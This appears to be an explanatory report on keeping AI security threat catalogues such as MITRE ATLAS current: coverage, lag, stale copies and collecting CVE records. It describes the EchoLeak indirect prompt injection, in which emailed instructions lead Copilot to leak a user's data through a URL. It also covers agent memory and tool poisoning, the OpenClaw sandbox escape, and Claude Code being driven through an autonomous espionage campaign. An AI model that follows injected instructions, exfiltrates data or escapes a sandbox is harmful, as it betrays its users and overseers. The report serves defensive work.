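# Keeping AI security threat catalogues current: collecting, extracting and classifying new threats

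## What an AI threat catalogue is and who keeps one

An AI threat catalogue is a maintained list of known ways to attack AI systems. Each entry describes one kind of attack, cites evidence for it and belongs to one or more categories. Security teams have long kept such lists for ordinary software, but some attacks work only on AI systems. For example, an attacker can write instructions into a web page that an AI assistant later reads and follows. The best-known AI threat catalogue is ATLAS, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2020. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Defenders use these lists to decide what to test and what to guard against, so an outdated catalogue leaves gaps in their testing and defences.

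In this field, a threat is something an attacker could do to a system, whether or not anyone has done it yet. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular product or model that an attacker could use. An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised access occurred or nearly occurred. A technique, which is the basic entry in ATLAS, is a named method of attack described independently of any particular product. A taxonomy is the set of categories, and the relations between them, used to organise a catalogue. People easily confuse these terms because one discovery can be recorded under several of them.

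### EchoLeak in a CVE record, a paper and a catalogue

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs, can read the mail and files of the employee who uses it. In January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a way to make it pass that material to an outsider, a flaw they named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends the employee an email whose instructions look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, follows the instructions and puts private data into a web address. The employee's software automatically contacts that address, sending the data with the request. Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Fortune (2025) broke the news on 11 June 2025, calling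 EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning one that doesn't require the victim to click on anything.

The flaw's official number is CVE-2025-32711. A CVE record is a public entry for one software vulnerability, with a unique number that lets people confirm they mean the same flaw. Microsoft is one of the organisations authorised to issue these numbers, so it wrote the record for its own product. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, holds a copy. Its one-sentence description is that "Ai command injection" in Copilot lets an attacker obtain information over a network. There is no mention of email or of prompt injection, the usual name for planting instructions in text that a language model reads, so a search of CVE descriptions for "prompt injection" would miss this flaw, one of the most discussed of its kind in 2025.

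Enrichment means adding severity, affected products and weakness type to a bare record, and in this case the enrichers disagreed on severity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs, scored it separately at 7.5 (high). Both agreed that the attack works over a network, needs no account and no action by the victim, and exposes confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the attack crosses from one security domain into another and lets the attacker alter something, while NVD's analysts judged that it does neither. Competent analysts can disagree about whether a leak through an assistant crosses a security boundary.

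The weakness type also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's August 2025 copy of the record, lists it as "command injection", while the later copy at GCVE lists a broader class of injection flaws. Neither label is specific to language models.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm and an "issue" as a harm that might yet happen, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak an incident and describe it as the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in a production AI system. But only researchers are known to have extracted any data, and Microsoft reported no sign of attacks on customers. EchoLeak therefore fits the database's definition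 of an issue better, though an editor who interprets "near-harm" broadly could classify it as an incident.

The research paper describes the chain of events, which the CVE record leaves out. Reddy and Gujral split the attack into six steps and name the defence that failed, or might have failed, at each. They also assign the steps to categories from OWASP's 2023 list of language-model risks. OWASP is a foundation whose volunteers publish ranked lists of software risks. This one vulnerability falls under five of the list's ten categories, including prompt injection and overreliance on the model's answers.

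ATLAS classifies the same events differently, using definitions that aren't specific to Copilot. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* covers malicious prompts in general, and its sub-entry *Indirect* covers prompts that reach the model through a separate channel, such as a database or website, which matches how EchoLeak got in. The way it sent data out fits another entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), "LLM Response Rendering", in which a user's software sends private data to the attacker by displaying the model's answer.

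The same technique can appear in many vulnerabilities over time. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these attacks, called EchoLeak an extended variant of something already seen in a dozen products, including Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which an email made Copilot gather data from the inbox and place it in a link. That version required a click, and Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, followed later in 2025. EchoLeak was a new vulnerability that used a largely old technique, so a catalogue of techniques didn't need a separate entry for it.

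### The main catalogues and record collections

Defenders also use several public collections besides ATLAS, CVE and NVD. OWASP keeps one list for applications built on language models and another for agents, AI systems that take actions through software tools. NIST publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models that learn from data. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, keeps numbered records of vulnerabilities in models and datasets.

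| Collection | Keeper | Unit recorded | Who may submit | How entries are approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, with companies in its research centre | Technique; also mitigations and case studies | Anyone, through contribution forms | MITRE's staff review and publish |
| OWASP lists for language-model and agent applications | OWASP's volunteer projects | Ranked risk, with attack scenarios and countermeasures | Volunteers who join the project | Project members settle each edition |
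| NIST adversarial machine learning taxonomy | NIST | Class of attack | No open submission; the public may comment on drafts | NIST's authors decide |
| CVE | The CVE Program, which MITRE operates | Vulnerability in a product | Anyone, by reporting to a numbering authority | The numbering authority decides and writes the record |
| NVD | NIST | CVE record with enrichment | Nobody directly; NVD takes in CVE records | NIST's analysts add their own assessment |
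| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Vulnerability, or a report of one | Outside contributors | The Alliance numbers and publishes entries |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Incident or issue, with the reports about it | Anyone | Editors decide whether a report opens a new incident or joins an old one |

Threat catalogues differ in what they count as one entry, and this matters more than who keeps them. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes a scenario in which hidden text on a web page makes a model leak a private conversation through an image link. This single entry covers both the injection and the data leak in an EchoLeak-style attack, while ATLAS lists them as separate techniques. The number of entries in OWASP's catalogue therefore can't be compared with the number in ATLAS.

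The meaning of "vulnerability" also varies from row to row. In CVE, it means a security flaw in a product. AVID's editors also accept ethical and performance problems, and Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a report with no attacker, in which a model rated the same neutral sentence differently depending on the country it named. Specialists disagree about what kind of collection AVID is. Krawczyk and colleagues list it with the vulnerability sources, while OWASP's *AI Security References* lists it under overviews of incidents.

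Catalogues that accept open submissions still don't capture everyone's experience. A CVE record depends heavily on the vendor when the vendor is also the numbering authority, as the single-sentence description of EchoLeak shows. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists sixteen companies that contributed to the latest phase of work on ATLAS, which MITRE now updates monthly. Five of the sixteen are banks. These contributors are a good sample of organisations that deploy AI under heavy regulation, but they probably don't represent small firms and hobbyists well.

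The collections also draw on each other. When MITRE added "Deepfake-Assisted Phishing" to ATLAS in April 2026, it cited ten records from the AI Incident Database, including the video call in which a fake finance chief reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE's staff used these records as evidence and derived the general method from them. Most of this report concerns how far software can help derive general methods from incident records.

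### Who uses a catalogue, and what a missing entry costs

Threat modellers review a system's design before release and ask what an attacker could do at each point. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests ATLAS for this work and says, without giving figures, that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Red teams, who attack their own organisation's systems with permission, use catalogue entries as a script. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for rehearsing attacks, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Auditors and compliance staff use a catalogue as a checklist. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, offers his own taxonomy for this purpose and points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify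 "known and foreseeable risks". A public catalogue is an obvious place to check which risks were already known.

A red team that drew up its tests from ATLAS in February 2025 would have found prompt injection and a 2023 entry for data leakage from language models, but not "LLM Response Rendering", which MITRE created on 15 April 2025. *Trust No AI* had already discussed leaks through images and links in December 2024. A team that worked strictly from the list could have tested whether its assistant would reveal secrets in conversation without checking what the chat window did with the answer. The threat modeller and the auditor would have had no entry for this to work from either.

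A gap in a catalogue can also go unnoticed, because analysts tend to file an event that has no proper category under the nearest one, and the statistics then look complete. Huwyler tested his taxonomy on 133 records from the AI Incident Database and reports that every one fitted. But the taxonomy has only nine top-level domains, and 81 of the 133 records went into one, "Misuse", which covers prompt injection, deepfakes and disinformation campaigns. Nearly any incident will fit into categories that broad, and a red team can learn very little from them about what to try.

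Microsoft already knew about prompt injection before EchoLeak, though. It had built a filter to detect it and had repaired a similar flaw in the same product a year earlier, so a missing catalogue entry was not to blame. A catalogue can alert the people who need to consider a threat, but it can't make their defences work.

### The stages of a continuous process

A keeper who wants to stay current has to repeat the same work as new evidence arrives. The work has six stages:

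1. Collect the documents that may describe a threat. For EchoLeak these would include the CVE record, Aim's own account, the news coverage and the academic paper.
2. Extract structured statements of who did what to which system. "An outsider sends instructions by email, and Copilot discloses the employee's files" is one. Each statement should keep its provenance, the record of which source, passage and date it came from.
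3. Map each extracted threat to one or more categories. Wording gets in the way here. Aim called EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", Microsoft's term for the general attack is "cross-prompt injection", the CVE record has "command injection", and MITRE's category is "indirect prompt injection". A threat that fits no category is an unmatched threat, and it may be new.
4. Merge the reports that concern the same thing, and grade the evidence. Four documents about EchoLeak are one vulnerability. ShadowLeak is another, even though the technique is much the same. ATLAS uses maturity grades to separate what is merely feasible from what attackers have really done.
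5. Review the result. A person who knows the field accepts, corrects or rejects each proposed change.
6. Revise the catalogue by adding, splitting, renaming or retiring entries. Where older records or other taxonomies depend on the old categories, the keeper also needs a crosswalk, a table that matches one set of categories to another.

Mistakes accumulate from stage to stage. If collection, extraction and mapping each catch 90% of what they should, and their misses are independent, together they catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A reviewer at stage five can remove a false entry but can't see a threat that was missed at stage one.

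### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score the automated stages against a reference set, a group of documents that experts have labelled by hand. Suppose the experts find 20 threats in these documents and a program returns 16. If 12 of those are among the experts' 20, the program has got 4 wrong and missed 8.

Precision is the share of the program's answers that are right: 12 of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the real threats that the program found: 12 of 20, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

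F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program can't score well by doing well on only one of them. If the documents contain 1,000 sentences, 20 of which each describe one threat, a program that returns all 1,000 has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of the two is 0.51, while F1 is 0.04.

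When there are many categories, researchers can pool the counts from all of them before computing F1 (micro-F1), or compute F1 for each category and average the results (macro-F1). Micro-F1 mostly reflects performance on the common categories. Macro-F1 gives a category with three examples as much weight as one with three hundred, so it better measures how a program handles rare threats.

F1 weights false alarms and misses equally, but for a threat catalogue a miss is usually worse. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in minutes, while a miss may leave a gap that nobody notices until an attacker uses it. Two programs with the same F1 can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a catalogue's keeper, and recall is usually the figure to check first.

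## How a catalogue goes out of date, and how to measure it

A threat catalogue can go out of date in four ways. The keeper may not yet have added a threat that is already public. The categories can stop fitting new threats, so that analysts can still classify each one but learn little from its category. The evidence can become outdated, since a 2021 demonstration may concern a model that nobody runs any more, or an attack shown in a laboratory may since have been used in a real break-in. Finally, other people's copies can fall behind. A company that copied ATLAS into a spreadsheet last year doesn't have the updates MITRE has published since.

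A single figure for how current a catalogue is would combine problems that need different fixes. Publishing more often mostly helps with missing entries. If the categories no longer fit, the keeper has to redesign them, and if the evidence is old, someone has to reread the entries. The keeper can do very little about an outdated copy on somebody else's website.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of distinct threats in the collected evidence that match a catalogue entry:

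coverage = distinct threats that match at least one entry / all distinct threats in the evidence

If a year's reports describe 50 distinct threats and 40 of them match a catalogue entry, coverage is 0.80. Each of the ten unmatched threats reflects either a gap in the catalogue or a mistake in the matching, and someone has to check which.

Coverage can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured over reports or distinct threats. Suppose 60 reports describe the same prompt injection attack, which is in the catalogue, and ten more each describe a different attack that is not. Coverage is 60 out of 70, or 86%, if we count reports, but 1 out of 11, or 9%, if we count distinct threats. A red team needs the second figure. Failing to merge reports of the same threat usually overstates coverage, because the attacks people write about most are the ones catalogues already contain.

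Coverage also depends on which documents the keeper collected, since a threat that appears in none of them can't be counted as missing from the catalogue. A keeper who searches for documents using the catalogue's own terms will tend to find threats that the catalogue already has.

Broad categories also raise coverage. A catalogue whose only entry was "attack on an AI system" would have 100% coverage. Huwyler's taxonomy has a milder form of this problem, with 61% of threats falling in its largest category. Calculating that share is a quick way to check whether a catalogue's categories are too broad.

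### Lag and the release interval

Lag is the time between the first public evidence of a threat and its appearance in the catalogue. It has two parts. The first is the curation delay, *c*, which runs from that evidence until a reviewer approves an entry, and includes the time taken to notice the threat and write it up. The second is the wait between approval and the next release.

Suppose releases come every *T* months and evidence arrives evenly over time. An entry that is ready the day after a release waits almost *T* months, and one that is ready the day before a release waits hardly at all. Every point in between is equally likely, so the average wait is half the interval:

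mean lag = c + T/2

The table gives the mean lag in months for three curation delays.

| Curation delay | Release every seven months | Release every month | Release every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 months | 9.5 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

Moving from a seven-month interval to a monthly one cuts the lag by three months, whatever the curation delay. That reduces the lag by two-thirds if the keeper needs one month to write an entry, and by just under a third if the keeper needs six. Moving from monthly to weekly cuts about twelve more days. No schedule can bring the lag below the curation delay, *c*. Once the interval is shorter than twice *c*, curation adds more to the lag than waiting does, and hiring another analyst will probably reduce the lag more than releasing more often.

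Mean lag also determines how many entries are missing at any moment. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. With four new threats a month and a three-month curation delay, a catalogue on a seven-month schedule lacks 4 × 6.5 = 26 threats on average, and one on a monthly schedule lacks 14. If 200 distinct threats are public, those numbers mean a coverage of 87% and 93%. (This assumes that every threat gets in eventually.)

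The formula has two problems when applied to real catalogues. First, releases rarely come at even intervals, and a threat is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. With uneven intervals, the average wait is the sum of the squared intervals divided by twice their sum, which is always more than half the average interval. Second, a keeper can only calculate the lag of threats that have entered the catalogue. A threat that has been public for two years and still has no entry adds nothing to the mean, so a keeper who adds the easy cases quickly and never gets to the hard ones will have a low mean lag. The keeper should therefore report the ages of the threats still waiting alongside the mean lag.

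### ATLAS's releases since 2021

MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the change log on the ATLAS website, lists eighteen months with an update between June 2021 and October 2025.

| Year | Months with an update |
|---|---|
| 2021 | June, July, October |
| 2022 | March, July, October |
| 2023 | January, February, April, October |
| 2024 | January, March, October |
| 2025 | March, April, August, September, October |

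The average interval is 3.1 months, so equal intervals would give an average wait of 1.5 months. The actual average wait is 2.1 months, about a third longer, because the intervals are uneven.

The longest gap between listed releases ran for seven months, from March to October 2024. *ATLAS STIX Based Framework for AI*, dogesec's guide to using the catalogue in machine-readable form, reproduces the header of data version 4.7.0, which gives a modification date of 1 October 2024. At least one finished or half-finished entry seems to have gone unreleased for most of that gap. ATLAS groups its techniques under tactics, the goals an attacker pursues at each stage, and MITRE's data file dates the creation of the tactic Command and Control (sending instructions to compromised systems) to 11 April 2024. If MITRE's staff drafted it then, the next listed release came nearly six months later.

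The catalogue's size at four dates shows how much of its growth is recent.

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170, probably including sub-techniques | | 57 |

The 2021 figures come from MITRE's release note (MITRE, 2021), and the September 2025 figures come from its change log. The November 2025 figures come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that credits MITRE's change log. The 2026 figures come from EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff. Its count of 170 "techniques" makes sense only as a total of techniques and sub-techniques, because the two together already came to 140 in November 2025. If so, ATLAS grew from 47 entries to 112 in its first four years and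 added another 58 in the next eleven months.

The number of tactics in ATLAS fell and then rose again. In 2021 MITRE imported fourteen of ATLAS's sixteen tactics from ATT&CK, whose matrix for company networks had fourteen at the time, including Command and Control and Lateral Movement (spreading from one compromised system to others). So MITRE apparently included both tactics at first, removed them, and added them back years later with new creation dates, and a reader who remembers ATLAS without them may well be right about an earlier year.

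The September 2025 update to ATLAS was the first to cover AI agents in depth. MITRE lists fifteen new techniques and sub-techniques, including planting false information in an agent's memory, stealing passwords from its configuration, discovering which tools it has, and getting it to send data out through one of those tools. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A defender who consulted ATLAS in June 2025 would have found none of the new entries and no Lateral Movement tactic.

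MITRE did this work with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity counts fourteen of the additions as joint work. By February 2026 the catalogue had more entries from Zenity, covering poisoned data that an agent's tools fetch, "clickbait" that lures AI browsers into unwanted clicks, and attacks that use an agent's own tools to destroy files (Zenity, 2026). These are sensible additions, but a vendor pays most attention to the products it protects. A burst of agent entries from one contributor is some evidence of where attacks were increasing, and it also reflects who volunteered to contribute.

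In spring 2026 MITRE and its industry partners finished a two-year project that, according to Cunningham and Dotter, produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, which cuts the average wait for a release to about half a month, so nearly all the remaining lag now comes from curation. A monthly release doesn't guarantee monthly changes, though. In MITRE's file for version 2026.07, the collection's last-modified date is 27 May 2026.

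Curation delays vary widely. The autumn 2024 release included a case study of ShadowRay, an attack on Ray, a program that spreads AI computing work across many machines. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), Ray's developers dealt with the flaws in late 2023, so the case study appeared at least nine months later.

MITRE reported a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent, much more quickly. According to MITRE (2026), a researcher discovered on 1 February 2026 that a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker take over the computer running the agent. The linked page reached OpenClaw's local control program, changed its settings and escaped the sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain the agent. Sundar (2026) announced MITRE's report in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* on 9 February, eight days after the discovery.

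Those two cases show that MITRE can work fast on a threat it prioritizes. They don't establish a trend from nine months to eight days, because OpenClaw got a special investigation and a report is not the same as a revised catalogue. The delay for an obscure threat that arrives in an ordinary month would be more informative, but measuring it requires a first-evidence date for every entry.

### NIST's much longer interval

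NIST revises its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning far less often. It published one edition in January 2024 and the next in March 2025, a little over fourteen months later. NIST (2026) announced the draft of a third on 9 November 2026, more than nineteen months after the second. Comments close on 18 December, so the final text will appear at least twenty months after the second edition, and probably later, since the 2024 edition took ten months to go from public draft to publication.

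A twenty-month interval adds an average wait of ten months to the curation delay. This wait matters less because the public draft lets people read the new categories well before they become final. NIST's entries are also broader than MITRE's, so the taxonomy can cover many new attacks without a new class. For example, a new way of hiding instructions in an agent's input is still indirect prompt injection.

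It can't accommodate a new kind of system as easily. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. Its number has also changed from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, and it uses the term "Super Intelligence" systems where earlier editions used "AI". Someone searching for the old number or terms could easily miss the draft.

### Full coverage with a poor fit

The best evidence on categories that no longer fit comes from a study of attackers who use AI rather than attacks on AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders mostly wanted help attacking ordinary computers and networks, so the relevant catalogue was ATT&CK, and the study can't show which attacks on AI systems are missing from ATLAS.

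Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack methods from the summaries and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The average was 16.7 actions per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. Because these figures are so close, an "action" is probably one technique counted once per account, however often the person used it. The most common activity was writing malware, which 560 of the 832 accounts did, narrowly ahead of disguising files or code to avoid detection.

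The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the scores because multiplying them would give a zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim.

The number of techniques turned out to be a poor guide to the score. The correlation was 0.27, and squaring it gives about 0.07, so the count accounts for some 7% of the variation in risk. Technical skill did about as badly, with a correlation of 0.28 against the rest of the score. (The study compares technique counts with risk. It doesn't directly test whether counts separate skilled attackers from unskilled ones, although the weak result for both makes it unlikely that counts would be much use for that either.)

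Guru and colleagues explain this by arguing that AI has made it easy to use many techniques. They suggest that five years ago, someone who used 16 techniques might have looked like a well-funded professional, whereas 16 is now the median for banned accounts. The choice of techniques was more informative about risk than the number. Common methods such as targeted phishing appeared about equally often among the highest-risk and lowest-risk actors, but the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 overall. However, the team says lateral movement is among the activities weighted most heavily in its scoring, so the weighting may account for some of that difference.

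The clearest misfit was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group whose espionage campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. The group scored 100, the maximum, with 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques. GTG-1002 had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a set of penetration-testing tools and let it carry out the attack stage by stage, choosing its own next steps. ATT&CK had entries for the individual stages but none for an AI that runs them in sequence without a person.

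All 13,873 observations matched an ATT&CK category, so coverage was 100%, but the catalogue still had no category for what made the most dangerous group dangerous. The perfect score isn't very surprising, because Anthropic's analysts were looking for the kinds of techniques ATT&CK lists. They would have either missed other behaviour during extraction or filed it under the nearest technique. Anyone maintaining a catalogue who wants to detect poor fit has to describe threats in plain language before consulting the catalogue.

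It's debatable whether this is ATT&CK's failure. A technique is something an intruder does, such as copying passwords from memory. The fact that an AI acted quickly with nobody watching describes how the whole operation was carried out, so a field on the campaign's record might hold it better than a new technique would. Guru and colleagues argue for identifiers, and say that Anthropic is discussing the matter with MITRE. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added techniques concerned with AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month report 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, which is five more techniques and four more sub-techniques than in April.

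The study suggests that ATLAS and other catalogues of attacks on AI could have full coverage and still have a serious gap. It does not estimate how often this happens. Its sample is also narrow, since it includes only people who used one company's models, got caught, and left enough detail for the analysts to study.

### Evidence that has aged

An entry can have the right name and category but rest on old evidence. Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded each technique by whether it has worked in research, in a realistic exercise or in a real attack. *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party reference page, notes that Microsoft confirmed memory poisoning of AI agents "in the wild" in February 2026, five months after MITRE added the technique. If MITRE had graded it in September as shown only in research or in an exercise, that grade would have been out of date by February.

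Evidence can also come to overstate a threat. A successful attack on a model that its maker has since withdrawn still counts as a success, and no grade exists for attacks that used to work. A red team that picks its tests by grade could spend a week on an attack that no current system is vulnerable to.

The natural measure of how current an entry is is the age of its newest evidence, and the measure for the whole catalogue is the median of those ages. The date of an entry's last edit is a poor substitute. For example, the first seven techniques in MITRE's 2026 file all have a creation date of 13 May 2021 and a modification date of 27 May 2026. It's much more likely that someone reformatted the whole file that day than rechecked the evidence for all seven. To distinguish a formatting change from a review of the evidence, maintainers have to record the date of each source separately.

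### Stale copies

In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, drafted a note on gaps in the existing catalogues. According to the note, ATLAS has no tactic for lateral movement or for command and control. But MITRE's file lists both tactics, with creation dates of 27 October 2025 for Lateral Movement and 11 April 2024 for Command and Control.

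Creation dates aren't release dates, so the tactic counts are a useful check on when each tactic became public. The September 2025 release had fifteen tactics. Today's file has sixteen, and only Lateral Movement has a later creation date, so Command and Control was already among the fifteen. Vectra AI counted sixteen in November 2025, which fits with Lateral Movement being added in that month's release. Both tactics had therefore been public for at least four months when the note came out.

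Other details in the note don't match MITRE's catalogues either. It proposes the identifiers T0090 to T0094 for new ATLAS techniques, although Zenity's account of the first 2026 update shows that MITRE had already reached T0101. It gives 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for version 16 of ATT&CK, but MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists those figures for version 18. Version 16 had 203 and 453, and MITRE's *Updates* (2024) shows that it went out of use in April 2025. The note seems to combine material from several dates, which is harder to spot than a copy that is entirely old because some of the numbers are recent.

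The note lists the poisoning of an agent's chain of tools as missing from ATLAS, and on this point it may have been right when it appeared. ATLAS now has a close match, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (T0110), which covers attackers who tamper with the tools an agent already uses. MITRE mostly numbers entries in order, so it probably added this one after the entries that Zenity described in February. A claim that something is missing from a catalogue should give the catalogue's version, because a later version may include it.

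The Alliance's note is not the only example. The page *MITRE ATLAS* gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for version 5.4.0, of February 2026, but Vectra AI gives the same figures for version 5.1.0, and the *MITRE ATLAS* page also lists techniques that MITRE added between the two versions. The page does warn that its counts come mainly from a vendor and that readers should check them.

Careful research can also go out of date before it is published. Guru and colleagues used the version of ATT&CK that was current during their work, and found that "Defense Evasion" was the largest tactic in their data, with 84.4% of the accounts. By the time they published in June 2026, version 19 had split that tactic, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe. Anyone comparing the study's percentages with newer data will first have to redo part of the mapping.

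If a copy of a catalogue carries a version number, a reader can easily measure how out of date it is by counting the releases since that version and the entries that changed in them. Now that ATLAS is published monthly, someone who refreshes their copy once a year will fall twelve releases behind, instead of about four. Entries reach the public sooner, but at any given time more of the people who rely on them will be reading an old version. If their copy has the wrong version number, as the Alliance's ATT&CK figures did, they have no easy way to find out that it is old.

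## Collecting from vulnerability reports

Vulnerability reports are the easiest evidence for a catalogue's keeper to collect, because most have a number, a date and a format that software can read. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data set built from the CVE Program's list of vulnerabilities, shows 17,004 new records in October 2026, up from 4,235 in October 2025. Probably only a few per cent of them concern AI systems, and a CVE record has no field that marks those, so they are hard to pick out.

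### Polling, joining and storing

The CVE Program publishes its list as a public repository with one file per record, so a script can fetch only the records that have changed since it last ran. Running it daily adds half a day to the average delay, which hardly matters for a catalogue released monthly.

More than 530 organisations can issue CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* (2026), and some of them write very little about the flaws they list, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. The collector therefore needs advisories as well as the CVE list. Advisories are notices that vendors and open-source projects publish about flaws in their own products. GitHub's advisory database is especially useful because many frameworks for building AI applications are open-source projects on GitHub. Each advisory there has its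 own number, starting with GHSA, and some have no CVE number.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), and a flaw's presence on it is evidence that attackers have used that flaw. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that only about 200 of 2026's roughly 95,000 CVEs had reached the list by mid-November. VulnCheck, a vulnerability data company, added 1,363 flaws to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The two figures may not be directly comparable, since VulnCheck's additions can include flaws from earlier years. Still, a flaw's absence from CISA's list is weak evidence that nobody has used it.

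The collector has to keep checking the KEV list after it has stored a record, because CISA may list the flaw later. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at NIST and two universities, reports that the median delay between CVE record and KEV listing was two to five days in every year since 2022, counting only flaws listed within 90 days.

The same flaw often appears in all of these sources. To join the copies, the collector uses the CVE number as a key and attaches every advisory and KEV entry that cites it. An advisory without a CVE number stays a separate record until somebody assigns one. Jerry Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) shows that GitHub issued 4,313 CVE numbers from January to April 2026, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, partly because its staff were assigning them to old advisories that had only a GHSA number. A collector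 that already held those advisories would count the same flaws twice unless it joined them to the new CVE records.

This numbering of old advisories, or backfilling, can also distort the lag. If an advisory came out in 2024 and its CVE record came out in 2026, a keeper who takes the CVE date as the first public evidence will make the catalogue look two years quicker than it was. The joined record should keep the earliest date from any source. (Joining by identifier can't detect two numbers for one flaw, or a number for a flaw that doesn't exist. Those problems belong to the later stage of merging and grading.)

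Finally, the collector should store every revision of a record instead of overwriting it. EchoLeak's weakness type changed after publication, and in September 2024 the CVE Program announced that it had corrected the dates on about 27,000 records from before 2023. Anyone who had calculated a lag from the old dates would get a different answer from the corrected ones, and would need the stored revisions to see why.

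### Checking the 100,000 figure

In November 2026, several outlets reported that the year's CVEs had passed 100,000 (e.g. Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). The claim came from VulnCheck, which counted 100,222 on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had only 97,664 the next morning.

The CVE Program's own data support the claim of 100,000 records in 2026, though perhaps not by 13 November. Epoch AI's monthly figures total 100,928 for 2026 up to 21 November, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025. If November's records arrived evenly, the total was about 96,300 on 13 November and passed 100,000 around 19 November.

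For January to October 2026, Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records from the same list, and Epoch AI counted 88,841, about 1% fewer. The counts probably differ because the two groups copied the list on different days and treated withdrawn records differently. A catalogue keeper who publishes a coverage figure should therefore give the date of the copy used.

Some of the hundred thousand records are backfilled, so the total overstates the number of newly discovered flaws. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching for flaws with AI tools, but most of those flaws are in ordinary software such as browsers and operating systems, so the rise doesn't mean that AI systems have become twice as vulnerable. Lbath and colleagues found 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that list an AI system as the finder. A careless search for "Claude" could therefore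 return a browser bug that Claude found, along with flaws in Claude itself.

### Four ways to select AI-related records

The maintainer of a catalogue has to decide which vulnerability reports count as AI-related and then find them. Deciding can be difficult. For example, a bug in a graphics-card driver could affect both AI models and video games, since both run on these cards, and an attacker would exploit it the same way in either case.

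There are four common filters, and EchoLeak's record is a good test of them.

| Filter | What it selects | What it tends to miss | What it wrongly admits | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product list | Records that name a known AI product | New products, and records with no vendor name | Ordinary bugs in listed products | Found, if Copilot is on the list |
| Keyword | Records with terms such as "LLM" in the text | Flaws described in other words | Other meanings of the same terms | Missed by "prompt injection", found by "Copilot" |
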